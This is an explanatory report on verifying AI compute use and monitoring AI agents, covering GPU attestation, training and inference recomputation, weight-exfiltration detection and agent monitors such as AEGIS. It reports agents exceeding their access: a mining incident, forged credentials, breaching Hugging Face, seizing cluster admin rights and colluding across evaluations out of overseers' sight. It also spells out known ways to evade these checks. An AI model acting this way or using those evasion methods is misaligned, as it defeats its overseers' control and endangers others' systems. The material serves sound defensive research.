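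When the GPU starts, a process called secure boot allows it to run only NVIDIA-signed firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The hardware then blocks any change to the firmware until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper on the feature.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an independent study by Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), points out that a verifier needs to know more than whether the firmware is signed. Signed firmware may contain a flaw, NVIDIA may have since withdrawn it, and somebody with access to the host can change the GPU's security settings. The GPU therefore also records what it loads, a process called measured boot. Each measurement is a hash, a short string computed from a piece of code or a setting, and any change to the original changes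 the hash.

The verifier then sends the GPU a nonce, a random number the verifier has never used before. The GPU signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. If an operator changes the firmware and sends a valid report saved before the change, the check fails because the old report contains the wrong nonce.

The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurements with the expected values. When NVIDIA builds a version of its driver or firmware, it generates these reference values, signs them, and publishes them through an online service.

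The GPU cannot handle attestation alone, because a job starts on the computer's main processor. NVIDIA requires an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment that the host cannot read or alter. This processor produces its own measurements. In the setup that Intel documents, two independent services check the measurements, one run by Intel and one by NVIDIA. Programs can start running on the GPU only after it passes its check.

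### What NVIDIA's report covers

NVIDIA lists six kinds of item that the GPU measures and the verifier compares with reference values:

- fixed hardware settings, which define the GPU's basic configuration
- the firmware, including the VBIOS, the code that starts the chip
- the state of the hardware as it starts up
- the GPU's states and settings while it is operating
- the microcode, low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU
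- signed proprietary data, which NVIDIA calls "opaque"

The verifier receives no information about the job itself, even from the fourth item. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed claims that a verifier can obtain about each GPU. They include the hardware model, the driver and VBIOS versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging is off, and whether the nonce and measurements match. None describes the program, model, data or user. The claims also include no readings of power, memory use or activity, so the report would not directly help a classifier.

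The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA, which makes the key, writes the firmware and publishes the values that count as correct. Outsiders can check little of this. Gu and colleagues found only one open-source component in the system, part of the driver. They could not establish which of two security processors on the chip produces the report, because NVIDIA's patents and a presentation conflict, though they judged that this made no difference to security. A company that already runs its models on NVIDIA's chips has accepted this dependence, but a government that suspects NVIDIA of helping a rival has good reason not to accept it.

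An attestation check can fail without tampering. On some Hopper GPUs, technicians can permanently switch off faulty memory channels so that the chip keeps working. This changes the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA warns that older drivers then report a mismatch.

### What a valid report leaves open

If the eight GPUs in the earlier example ran in confidential mode, the reports for Monday's approved run and Tuesday's unapproved one could differ only in their nonces and signatures. NVIDIA designed the feature this way because customers want to move their programs to confidential mode without rewriting them. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that, after attestation, programs run the same way as on a regular GPU. A GPU with a valid report could therefore be used for training, inference or mining.

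NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", so an agent that logs in at night may be using a machine that was last checked in the morning. Repeating the check every minute would help detect later changes to the settings, but it would not reveal a new job, because the attestation report does not list jobs.

A company can learn more from attestation if it limits what the approved software can do. If a virtual machine can run only an inference server, training would require different software, which would change the processor's measurements. This could work for GPUs that serve customers. On a research cluster, however, staff and agents need to run new code, and the company can learn almost nothing about that code from a report that identifies the environment it runs in.

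*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes work by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, on credible records of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the processor and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. Unlike the methods discussed so far, the full signed logs would let an auditor see that Tuesday's run used different data from Monday's.

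The auditor would still need a separate record of which data was approved. The logs also cover only what ran in the recorded environment. Petrie and Aarne note that this kind of protection makes a record harder to falsify but does not stop a developer from running other software without a record.

Attestation can also control access to a company's models. According to NVIDIA, a customer can wait until a virtual machine has passed attestation before sending it secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model's weights. An agent then couldn't load the encrypted weights in an environment of its own. The agent could still misuse the model inside an approved environment, or download an open-weight model that needs no key.

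### Protection for the customer, and its limits

Confidential computing assumes that the customer is honest and the host may not be. When a company monitors its own agents, the agent is the untrusted customer and the security team runs the host, so the protections may hinder the team's monitoring. NVIDIA disables performance counters in full confidential mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health. ShadowScope and Wave, the counter-based methods described earlier, would lose the data they need. If an agent could start its own confidential virtual machines, the company would have to put a monitor inside each one or decide who may start them.

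The slowdown is small. NVIDIA measured a drop of 1.0% to 7.5% in tokens generated per second on Blackwell GPUs running a language model with 397 billion parameters. It did not test training.

Scale is a greater difficulty. The white paper describes virtual machines with up to eight GPUs each, so a verifier checking a training run on 10,000 GPUs would have to combine reports from at least 1,250 virtual machines and confirm that they all belonged to the same run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) lists attestation across many machines as an open research question. Attestation already covers part of the network, since NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends it to several of the company's network cards and a switch chip.

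In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines broke some of the protections of confidential computing. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues report that NVIDIA regards such attacks as out of scope. In its white paper of August 2025, the company had already promised protection only against "basic physical attacks" and excluded "sophisticated" ones. This exclusion matters little to a company guarding against its agents, because an agent that can only send commands to a server cannot carry out a physical attack. It is a serious problem for an inspectorate, because the operator being checked owns the machines and can work on them undisturbed.

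### Three guarantees for a classifier

Attestation may be more useful for protecting a monitor than for identifying jobs. Rahman and Tajdari list three hardware guarantees their classifier would need if the operator were dishonest. Parts of each guarantee exist, but not in the form a classifier needs.

| Guarantee | Deception it would prevent | What exists today | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
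| Protected readings | Falsifying a reading before the monitor receives it | Firmware that NVIDIA signs and the GPU checks at startup | A verified path from the GPU's sensors to the monitor |
| Authenticated channel | Replacing readings on their way to the verifier, or replaying old ones | A hardware key that signs attestation reports with a fresh nonce | Power and activity readings signed in the same way |
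| Secure boot of the monitor | Swapping the classifier for one that labels everything as inference | Attestation of the software in a confidential virtual machine | A classifier built and tested to run under attestation |

The first guarantee is the hardest to obtain, and the other two are of little use without it. A signature proves which chip sent a number, but it is still valid if someone falsified the number before the chip signed it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that, in general, a security module's output is only as reliable as the data it receives. Monfared and colleagues write that an operator with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no protected log of its use.

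A company whose agents have only ordinary accounts already has much of the first guarantee, since a tenant cannot alter the provider's instruments. The company would need the hardware version if an agent took over the host. Attestation might then still reveal changes to the monitor's software, provided that the verifier ran on a separate machine.

O'Gara and colleagues propose building secure meters into future chips. Today's performance counters exist to help programmers find faults, and users can reset them. A secure meter would count events such as arithmetic operations, memory transfers and data leaving the chip, and could be reset only under agreed conditions. Totals that must survive a power cut would go into a counter that can only increase. The chip would sign the values with a private key that never leaves it.

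Meters like these could help detect jobs as small as Tuesday's LoRA run, whose energy use would be indistinguishable from normal daily variation. An exact count of operations could expose the run, but only if the company also knew exactly how many operations its approved jobs required.

It is unclear how much data a trusted component would need to classify workloads reliably. O'Gara and colleagues think that performance counters might be enough, or that the component might have to inspect the GPU's memory. A component with more access could leak more secrets and would give attackers more to target.

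### A separate processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. A second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the world, where it could observe the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both chips and erase their secret keys if anyone tried to open it. The design would be open source, so that countries that do not trust NVIDIA or each other could inspect it.

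Petrie and Aarne list five sources that a guarantee processor could use to check a workload: the contents of memory, the instructions sent to the chip, network traffic, performance counters and power. Using several would make deception harder, because the operator would have to falsify them all consistently. An existing prototype uses detailed power measurements, so it is closer to the probes in the earlier sections than to the full design.

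A guarantee processor with access to the data itself could produce signed "receipts" that record which data a chip processed and how. A receipt could include a hash of the training data. If the company kept hashes of the datasets it had approved, the hash from Tuesday's run would not match any of them. Receipts could also show that nothing else ran, which ordinary logs cannot do. An operator would show that the computation on all of its receipts, including those for idle time, adds up to the full capacity of its chips. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that no such device could answer some questions, since "malicious intent is not a technical property observable on-chip."

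No complete flexHEG exists. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but their own estimates suggest this was optimistic for a version built into the chip. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to change their designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier development. Modified network cards or other parts added to existing machines could arrive sooner, though an operator might find them easier to disconnect. Firmware changes would be faster still, but they require the manufacturer's help and rely on the chip's existing security.

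The enclosure is hard to engineer. Petrie and Aarne count only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the American standard for protecting cryptographic hardware, all from IBM or Private Machines. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out hundreds of watts of heat without leaving a gap that an attacker could use. Petrie and Aarne think a simpler enclosure that only shows signs of tampering would be enough if the verifier can inspect the machines.

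### Timing tests for an untrusted machine

Every design above needs some part of the machine that the operator cannot corrupt. Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that would still be informative without such a part. In their tests, the verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times the reply. A GPU that is busy with other work takes longer, and the operator cannot hide the delay by changing a reading.

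Three of the researchers' four tests measure computing speed. The first has the GPU solve guessing puzzles like those in cryptocurrency mining. The second gives it long chains of calculations in which each step depends on the previous result. The third has it multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, which occupies the same circuits that language models use most. The researchers ran the first two on a T4, an older and smaller data-centre GPU, and the third on an H100. The GPUs replied more slowly when they were also running a language model, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

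The fourth test measures memory. The verifier has the GPU store a 60-gigabyte block of random data. At random moments, up to two minutes apart, the verifier sends new nonces, which the GPU must combine with data from the block to return a hash. The GPU replies quickly if the block is still in its own memory, and more slowly if the operator has moved the block to the computer's main memory to make room for something else. Over 550 measurements on an H100, the difference between the two cases was more than 350 milliseconds. When the researchers loaded a model with 72 billion parameters, the GPU's memory could not hold both the model and the block, so part of the block moved to main memory and the reply was visibly late.

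Running the speed tests continuously draws extra power and noticeably slows the permitted work. The memory test barely slows that work, but its block fills three-quarters of the memory on an 80-gigabyte H100. The memory test is therefore better suited to confirming that a chip is not running anything large, for example under an agreement to leave chips idle, than to monitoring a busy cluster. It could also miss a small job, since the weights of the 8-billion-weight model in the earlier example would fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes.

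Rahman and Tajdari cite the study as work on detecting training, but none of its tests compared training with inference. The delays show that a GPU is busy and roughly how busy, which is less information than a classifier can get from trusted readings. Monfared and colleagues did not measure detection or false-positive rates, and they left the threshold for a suspiciously late reply to future work. They also accept that an operator could use another GPU of the same model to answer the puzzles, so a verifier would need to know how many of those GPUs the operator has.

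## Recomputing declared training and inference

Attestation identifies the software that a machine loaded, but the verifier must still trust the operator's account of what that software computed. Recomputation checks that account. The operator records each job, and the verifier reruns part of the record on hardware it trusts and compares the results. A training record also lists the data, so it could show the difference between Monday's and Tuesday's runs, which power measurements and NVIDIA's attestation reports don't reveal.

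### Why a rerun rarely matches exactly

Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Between 256 and 512, bf16, a 16-bit format common in language models, can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first and then adding the result to 256 gives 258.

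A GPU adds up thousands of products at a time, in an order set by its software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that this order often depends on how many requests a server is handling at once, which changes from moment to moment. The order also varies with the type of GPU, the software version and the number of GPUs sharing the work. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers gave a language model the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off and got 80 different answers. Software that fixes the order can remove much of this variation, but only while the hardware, model and program stay the same.

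The differences build up during training because each step starts from the result of the one before. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the whole training of a small image classifier with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The final weights differed from the originals by about 96% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated one step at a time, the difference was about 0.1%. Settings that make a GPU's arithmetic more repeatable cut the full-run difference to about 57%, but they slowed training and made the classifier less accurate. A verifier therefore has to rerun short stretches and decide how large a difference to accept.

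### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work that a developer distributes to other people's machines. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, as most developers already do in case a run crashes. The trainer also records which examples each step used, a cryptographic signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate.

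The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random or come from a model with a valid record of its own. It then measures how far the weights moved from each checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) to the next, and reruns the stretches with the largest moves. Honest training tends to proceed in small steps, so a large jump is a likely sign of forgery. A stretch passes if the distance between the recorded checkpoint at its end, *W*, and the verifier's own result, *W′*, is at most a threshold δ. The verifier sets δ above the difference that rounding normally causes and well below the distance between two unrelated models.

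The amount of training the verifier must rerun depends on how often the trainer saves checkpoints. In the experiments, one pass through the data took 390 steps. With a checkpoint every 39 steps, checking the largest weight change between checkpoints in each pass would mean rerunning a tenth of the training.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much computing as honest training. Another team soon disputed this, and in 2022 all seven original authors abandoned the claim in a paper with Congyu Fang, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They produced forgeries that passed the check and took far less computing than earlier ones, and concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves. A record that passes is still some evidence of honest training, but its value depends on whether the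 verifier's checks cover the known forgeries.

The original scheme also assumed that the forger was a thief who had the finished model but not the training record. An operator hiding a forbidden training run would be a stronger opponent. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that such an operator has the true record to work from and might spend more on the forgery than on the run itself.

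### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) had the stricter goal of showing that a model came from the declared data and no other. The trainer hands over a transcript containing the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier can rerun suspicious segments as before, then divide the mismatch by the distance the weights moved in that segment. The paper also added two checks that require less computation.

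The first check makes it hard to invent a false training history for a finished model. The trainer computes a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to generate the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single bit of the data would produce a completely different order, so the trainer cannot swap in another dataset afterwards and keep the same checkpoints.

The second check uses the fact that a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than other examples. The researchers define memorization of an example *d* at a given checkpoint as the average error on data held back from training minus the error on *d*. On average, memorization was highest at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on *d*. If the declared examples show no such peak, the model probably did not train on them at that point.

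The researchers tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. By examining 1% of the data, they could detect when the trainer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of a segment's declared examples. They estimate that their new checks add 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any segments that the verifier reruns.

Undeclared additions are harder to find because the verifier cannot test for examples it does not know about. When Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% extra data, all of it computer code, to one of 18 segments, the memorization check did not detect it. An unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition, and rerunning the segment confirmed it. But they acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. An agent could therefore add some of its own examples to an approved run without being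 detected.

The scheme also does not cover reinforcement learning. It requires the trainer to fix the order of the data before training begins, but in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during training. This is a serious gap for companies that develop agents, because reinforcement learning is one of their main training methods.

### Checking which model wrote an answer

Inference is easier to recompute than training, because the weights stay fixed and errors do not carry over from one answer to the next. The verifier can also work faster than the server did, because it already has the finished answer and can process all the tokens at once, as in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

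Cryptographic methods can prove that a computation was correct without rerunning it, but they are far too slow for this purpose. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate in *TOPLOC* that one such method would take about 23 days to produce a proof for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Their method compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token. Once every 32 tokens, the server saves the 128 largest activations from the last layer, since rounding affects large numbers least. A compact encoding reduces the record to 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for all the activations of a model with 8 billion weights. The verifier recomputes the activations and rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 differ in rough size, or if the finer digits differ too much.

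Ong and colleagues reported no errors. Honest reruns on different GPUs and software produced at most 28 mismatches in size. Changing the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model at least 125. The researchers chose the limit of 38 after analysing honest reruns, so the lack of false alarms on those reruns is unsurprising. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works. Saving the record took about a quarter of a millisecond per token.

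A matching record shows that the stated model could have processed the text, but not that the model generated it. Ong and colleagues also expect light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a switch to a different model. An agent that replaced an approved model with a lightly fine-tuned copy might therefore pass the check.

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of words directly. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the server's software commonly adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed. A verifier with the same seed can regenerate them and work out which token should have won. The verifier then computes a gap for each token:

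gap = (*s*ᵥ + *Tr*ᵥ) − (*s*ₐ + *Tr*ₐ)

Here *v* is the token the verifier expected, *a* is the token in the answer, *s* is a token's score, *r* is its random number, and *T* is the temperature, which controls how much randomness the server adds. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which happened for more than 98% of tokens from honest servers. Rounding causes small gaps when two tokens are nearly tied, while a different model or setting causes more or larger gaps.

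A single token provides little evidence, so the verifier averages the gap over many. The researchers tested whether this could detect a server that had cut costs by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. With 300 tokens, the method separated honest from altered servers almost perfectly, even with false positives capped at 1%. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one mixture-of-experts model, the standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes when the honest answers came from a mix of GPU types.

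This method needs no extra work from the server, and the verifier can check a small random sample of answers. A second version compares compressed activations. It needs no seed and detected the 4-bit model from two tokens, but like TOPLOC it cannot confirm the choice of words. Both versions require the model's weights, so a company can use them on its own servers, but an outside customer can use them only for models with published weights.

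### Finding stolen weights in ordinary answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) applies the same idea to theft. It assumes an attacker controls an inference server and hides pieces of the model's weights in its answers. The answers can read normally, so filters that look for strange text may miss them. But to carry the hidden data, some tokens have to differ from those the seed would have produced.

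In this design, a separate machine logs every prompt, answer and seed. An isolated server reruns a random sample and estimates how likely it is that rounding alone could have produced each token. The security team investigates the unlikely tokens. To avoid detection, an attacker has to stay within the small variation that rounding causes, which limits how much hidden information each answer can carry.

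For a model with 30 billion weights, the researchers report that less than 0.5% of the usual capacity remained. In their example, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-positive rate as 0.01 in its abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions, a hundredfold difference that would matter a great deal on a server that produces millions of tokens a day.

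Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how quickly small per-token error rates add up over an answer. On four honest models, 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens failed to match on a rerun, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one mismatch. They also tested the earlier classifier with an alarm that went off at the first token the classifier labelled dangerous. Over 250 answers, this alarm went off on at least 98% of honest servers. It also missed every attack by an attacker who did not know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine results over time, so these figures count against this alarm rather than their whole design.

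The replacement adds up evidence across answers. It works like a gambler who starts with one coin and, before each answer arrives, bets that it will contain more suspicious mismatches than honest servers normally produce. If the server is honest, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 200 coins is at most 1 in 200. The researchers set the alarm at 200 coins and, after allowing for errors in measuring the normal rate, put the chance of any false alarm at no more than 1%, however long the monitor runs.

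In tests, the new alarm never went off on an honest server. It caught every attack made without the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Attackers who knew the seed could leak data more slowly, hiding it in places where rounding often causes mismatches anyway. On two ordinary models, the alarm caught all of the fastest of these leaks and some or none of the slowest. On two mixture-of-experts models, it caught almost none of these leaks within 250 answers. The test sequences all reused a limited set of recorded answers, so the results are less certain than 1,000 sequences per test would suggest.

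The leaks that escaped detection carried at most about 0.05 bits per token. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 160 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 5,000. The 1% guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay as they were when the team measured the normal rate. A company that updates its servers every week would have to measure that rate again after each update.

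### Accounting for everything a chip did

A correct record shows that the declared work took place, but undeclared work could still have run before, after or alongside it. Shavit noted in 2023 that a company could publish verified records of its training runs and still have trained other models in secret.

He proposes starting from the chips instead of the records. At random moments, firmware on each chip would pause its work, copy the part of its memory that holds model weights, and store a hash of the copy where the operator cannot change it. The operator would keep the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and for every stored hash the operator would have to produce a record of a training run that results in those exact weights. A secret run would leave hashes that the operator could not match to any genuine record. The moments have to be random because an operator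 who knew the schedule could load weights from a declared run just before each copy was made. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors did not know about.

The number of inspections needed depends mainly on the share of the operator's chips that a forbidden run would need. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, so a chip that trains for a whole month has about a 95% chance of recording at least one. He calculates how many H100s the inspectors would have to check each year for a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

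| Size of the run | Owner of 1,000 chips | Owner of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, about 3 × 10²³ operations | 243 | 24,300 |
| About 30 times larger | 7 | 771 |

The plan works much better for large runs than for small ones. With one snapshot every ten days, there is about a 1 in 1,150 chance of capturing Tuesday's LoRA run during its 12.5 minutes of GPU time.

The scheme also depends on parts that do not exist yet. The firmware has to resist tampering, and the training records have to be hard to forge, which Shavit regards as an open problem. He also did not know of a straightforward way to tell from a chip's memory whether it was training a model or doing other work, such as simulating the climate. Until somebody finds one, he expects that some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee would cover only the rest. The operator would also need a record of every training run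 on the sampled chips, however small, because an inspector cannot tell from a piece of memory how large a run it came from.

Three proposals described earlier account for other resources: Monfared and colleagues' test for memory, the flexHEG receipts for computing capacity, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham's reruns for energy. Each leaves some of its resource unaccounted for, and an agent's job on a single GPU may be small enough to fit within that amount.

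### Unapproved work by an agent

Suppose a company requires a record of every training job, and an agent starts Tuesday's run with data that is not on the approved list. If the agent submits an accurate record, the rerun will match, and the security team can see that the data is unapproved. If it submits a copy of Monday's record instead, the rerun will produce Monday's weights, which won't match Tuesday's. The team can detect this as long as it gets Tuesday's weights from the storage system and not from the agent. The job is short enough to rerun in full, so the team would not need to sample.

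If the agent submits no record, as with covert mining or a second copy of a model on idle GPUs, there is nothing to rerun. Recomputation is therefore most useful when an agent misuses a job that the company already knows about.

| What the agent does | What rerunning the records would show |
|---|---|
| Trains on data that differs from the declared data | A mismatch, unless the difference is small |
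| Replaces the model that answers prompts | A mismatch, though a lightly fine-tuned copy might pass |
| Hides data in a model's answers | Fast leaks in most cases, but few of the slowest |
| Starts a job without a record | Nothing |
| Uses the declared model for an unapproved purpose | A match |

These results also assume that the agent cannot alter the records or predict which ones the team will check. Rinberg and colleagues require a log that users can add to but not edit, and a secret method of choosing samples. An agent that maintains the company's servers might have access to both.

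When an agent uses an approved model for a purpose of its own, the server still runs the model correctly, and the tokens match as well as they do for any other customer. The log contains the agent's prompts, but somebody would have to read them to notice that they are unrelated to its task.

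## Comparing an agent's behaviour with its assigned task

Finding out whether an agent is using an approved model for an unapproved purpose requires comparing its actions with its assigned task. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that does part of this comparison automatically on scientific computing clusters. OpenAI uses other software for the same purpose on its own agents. Both systems examine an agent's actions rather than the physical traces of its work.

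### Valid credentials, unapproved actions

A computing cluster normally checks who is logging in and which files and machines that account may use. When a researcher starts an agent under their own account, the agent gets all of the researcher's access, including the files of every project they work on and the right to submit jobs.

Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with hijacked agents, which follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a data file or a tool's output. A hijacked agent has a genuine login and opens only files that its user may open, so checks on identity and permissions don't detect the hijacking. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to its own language model, and the agent can send data out through that connection.

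ROME may have started mining without instructions from an outsider, but a defence that compares an agent's actions with its task does not depend on why the agent departed from it. However, Li and colleagues are too optimistic about agents that are not hijacked. They write that authentication blocks "rogue agents", but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found valid Hugging Face credentials online and forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's own services.

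### How AEGIS works

Each agent starts with a profile of what its task permits. The profile can limit the folders the agent may read, the network addresses it may contact, the amount of data it may send, the tools it may use, its running time, and its communication with other agents. The user can write the profile, a language model can draft it from a description of the task, or the site can supply a template. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive one.

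A probe in each machine's operating system records which files the agent opens, which connections it makes and which programs it starts. Once a second, the probe sends a signed summary to a central verifier. Li and colleagues call this behavioural attestation. It covers what the agent does while running, whereas NVIDIA's attestation covers the GPU's firmware and settings.

The verifier compares each summary with the profile. It also compares agents with one another, because two agents together could take out data that neither could take out alone. If one agent writes a file and another soon reads it, the verifier can raise an alarm.

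AEGIS then responds to violations, mainly through the scheduler. It slows the agent down for a minor violation. For more serious ones, it cuts the agent off from shared files, suspends the job, or ends the job and cancels the agent's credentials.

In the earlier example, a profile could permit only the folder of customer-support transcripts that the manager approved on Monday. Tuesday's run would read other data, and AEGIS could flag it about a second later. But if the profile permitted the whole project folder, or any folder the agent could add files to, both runs would comply.

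The probe also takes no readings from the GPU, so it would record the start of a training program and the files the program read, but little about the hours of computation that followed.

### What the experiments measured

The researchers ran AEGIS on one server with 256 AMD processor cores. They tried four attacks three times each, with instructions that came from a shared data file, another user's job on the same machine, a compromised tool, or several agents working together. AEGIS detected all 12 attempts in the first summary after each attack began.

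The median delay was half a second, mostly because the researchers launched each attack halfway through the one-second interval between summaries. With summaries every ten seconds, the delay was five seconds.

Detecting an attack within half a second can still be too late. The agents typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. They sent almost the same amounts in simulations where the same attacks ran to completion, so the alarm probably came after nearly all of the data had gone. These test messages were tiny, but an agent with a 10-gigabit connection could send about 625 megabytes in half a second. Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS can contain an attack but not prevent its first step.

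The simulations also compared AEGIS with simpler defences. A filter on outgoing data, a log of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two of the four attacks, and a monitor that looked for unusual behaviour in each agent separately caught none. AEGIS caught three with its default settings, and all four with an optional list of known malicious instructions turned on. The researchers also tried a minimal profile that listed only permitted folders, and it caught none. Four attacks are too few for these counts to mean much, but the last result shows that detection depends heavily on what the profile contains.

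AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 permitted actions in six workflows, one of which was a machine-learning training pipeline. Forty-two actions are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. Even if they were independent and typical, the true rate could be as high as 7% per action, at 95% confidence, and a busy agent may take thousands of actions a day. The researchers also designed the workflows themselves. Real agents often discover halfway through a task that they need another file or tool, which a narrow profile would not include.

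The computing overhead was small. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the server's processor time at the one-second setting. In the worst cases, the probe slowed programs that only opened files by 24% and programs that only read files by 28%. In simulations with ten agents, the total overhead was 0.33% for jobs that mostly calculate and 3.87% for jobs that mostly read and write data. A training run would probably be nearer the lower figure.

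These results assume that the site controls both how jobs start and how AEGIS stops them, and that nobody has tampered with the operating system, the probe or the scheduler. A company can meet these conditions on its own cluster, but an inspectorate checking a hostile operator cannot. A company could also lose that control to an agent. On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

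### Job records, accounts and quotas

A scheduler such as Slurm can record each job's account, the machines and GPUs assigned to it, and when it started and ended. If the company also requires an approval number for every job, the security team can use these records to trace a busy GPU to an approval, which it can't do from chip measurements. For Tuesday's run, the team would find either no approval or Monday's approval, which covered different data.

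A quota limits how much computing an account can use, even when no one is monitoring it. It works best against large jobs. At the speed assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million GPU-hours, far more than any company would allow a single agent. Tuesday's run would take only about 0.2 GPU-hours, so an agent with a weekly quota of 100 GPU-hours could do about 480 such runs a week.

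The link between a job and an approval is weaker when an agent works under an engineer's account. The scheduler records the engineer's name for both the engineer's jobs and the agent's, and the agent can use the engineer's whole quota. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own account, limited to one project, and recording who is responsible for that agent.

Separate accounts do not help when the agent starts unapproved work inside an approved job. Once the scheduler has assigned eight GPUs to a job for a day, it does not normally need to approve each program that the job runs. AEGIS could record a new program, but a profile that allows the agent to run Python scripts would also allow an unapproved script, unless that script used different files or connections from the approved one.

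The Hugging Face incident happened inside approved jobs. OpenAI had started the cybersecurity evaluations itself, and the agents were supposed to work on separate tasks. Instead, they used a service for installing software packages as a message board, where they shared discoveries and pooled "work and computing power across separate evaluations", as OpenAI put it. A scheduler would have shown approved evaluations, and a perfect classifier would have shown the inference they required. AEGIS's check for files passed between agents targets this kind of cooperation. But the agents were allowed to use the package service, so a verifier would probably also have needed the service's own logs.

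### What AI companies have said about their monitoring

OpenAI has published the most detail. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on the company's monitor for internal coding agents, which had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 sessions, fewer than 1 in 10,000, triggered a moderate alert. Many of these were deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the most severe alert. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is a fairly weak check on the monitor, because employees can report only what they notice.

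OpenAI wrote in August that it had been monitoring the "significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use and many of its largest reinforcement learning runs, but not the evaluations in which the July incident took place. It estimated that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to make the monitor better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

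Staff had also received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A more accurate detector would not have corrected that decision. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

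OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the expanded system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated reviewers, which examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the whole session. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, lists four automated layers, followed by a human response.

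In August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the rule covered all inference with tools. The company estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. Collecting Rahman and Tajdari's GPU readings adds almost no overhead, but the readings contain far less information about what an agent is doing.

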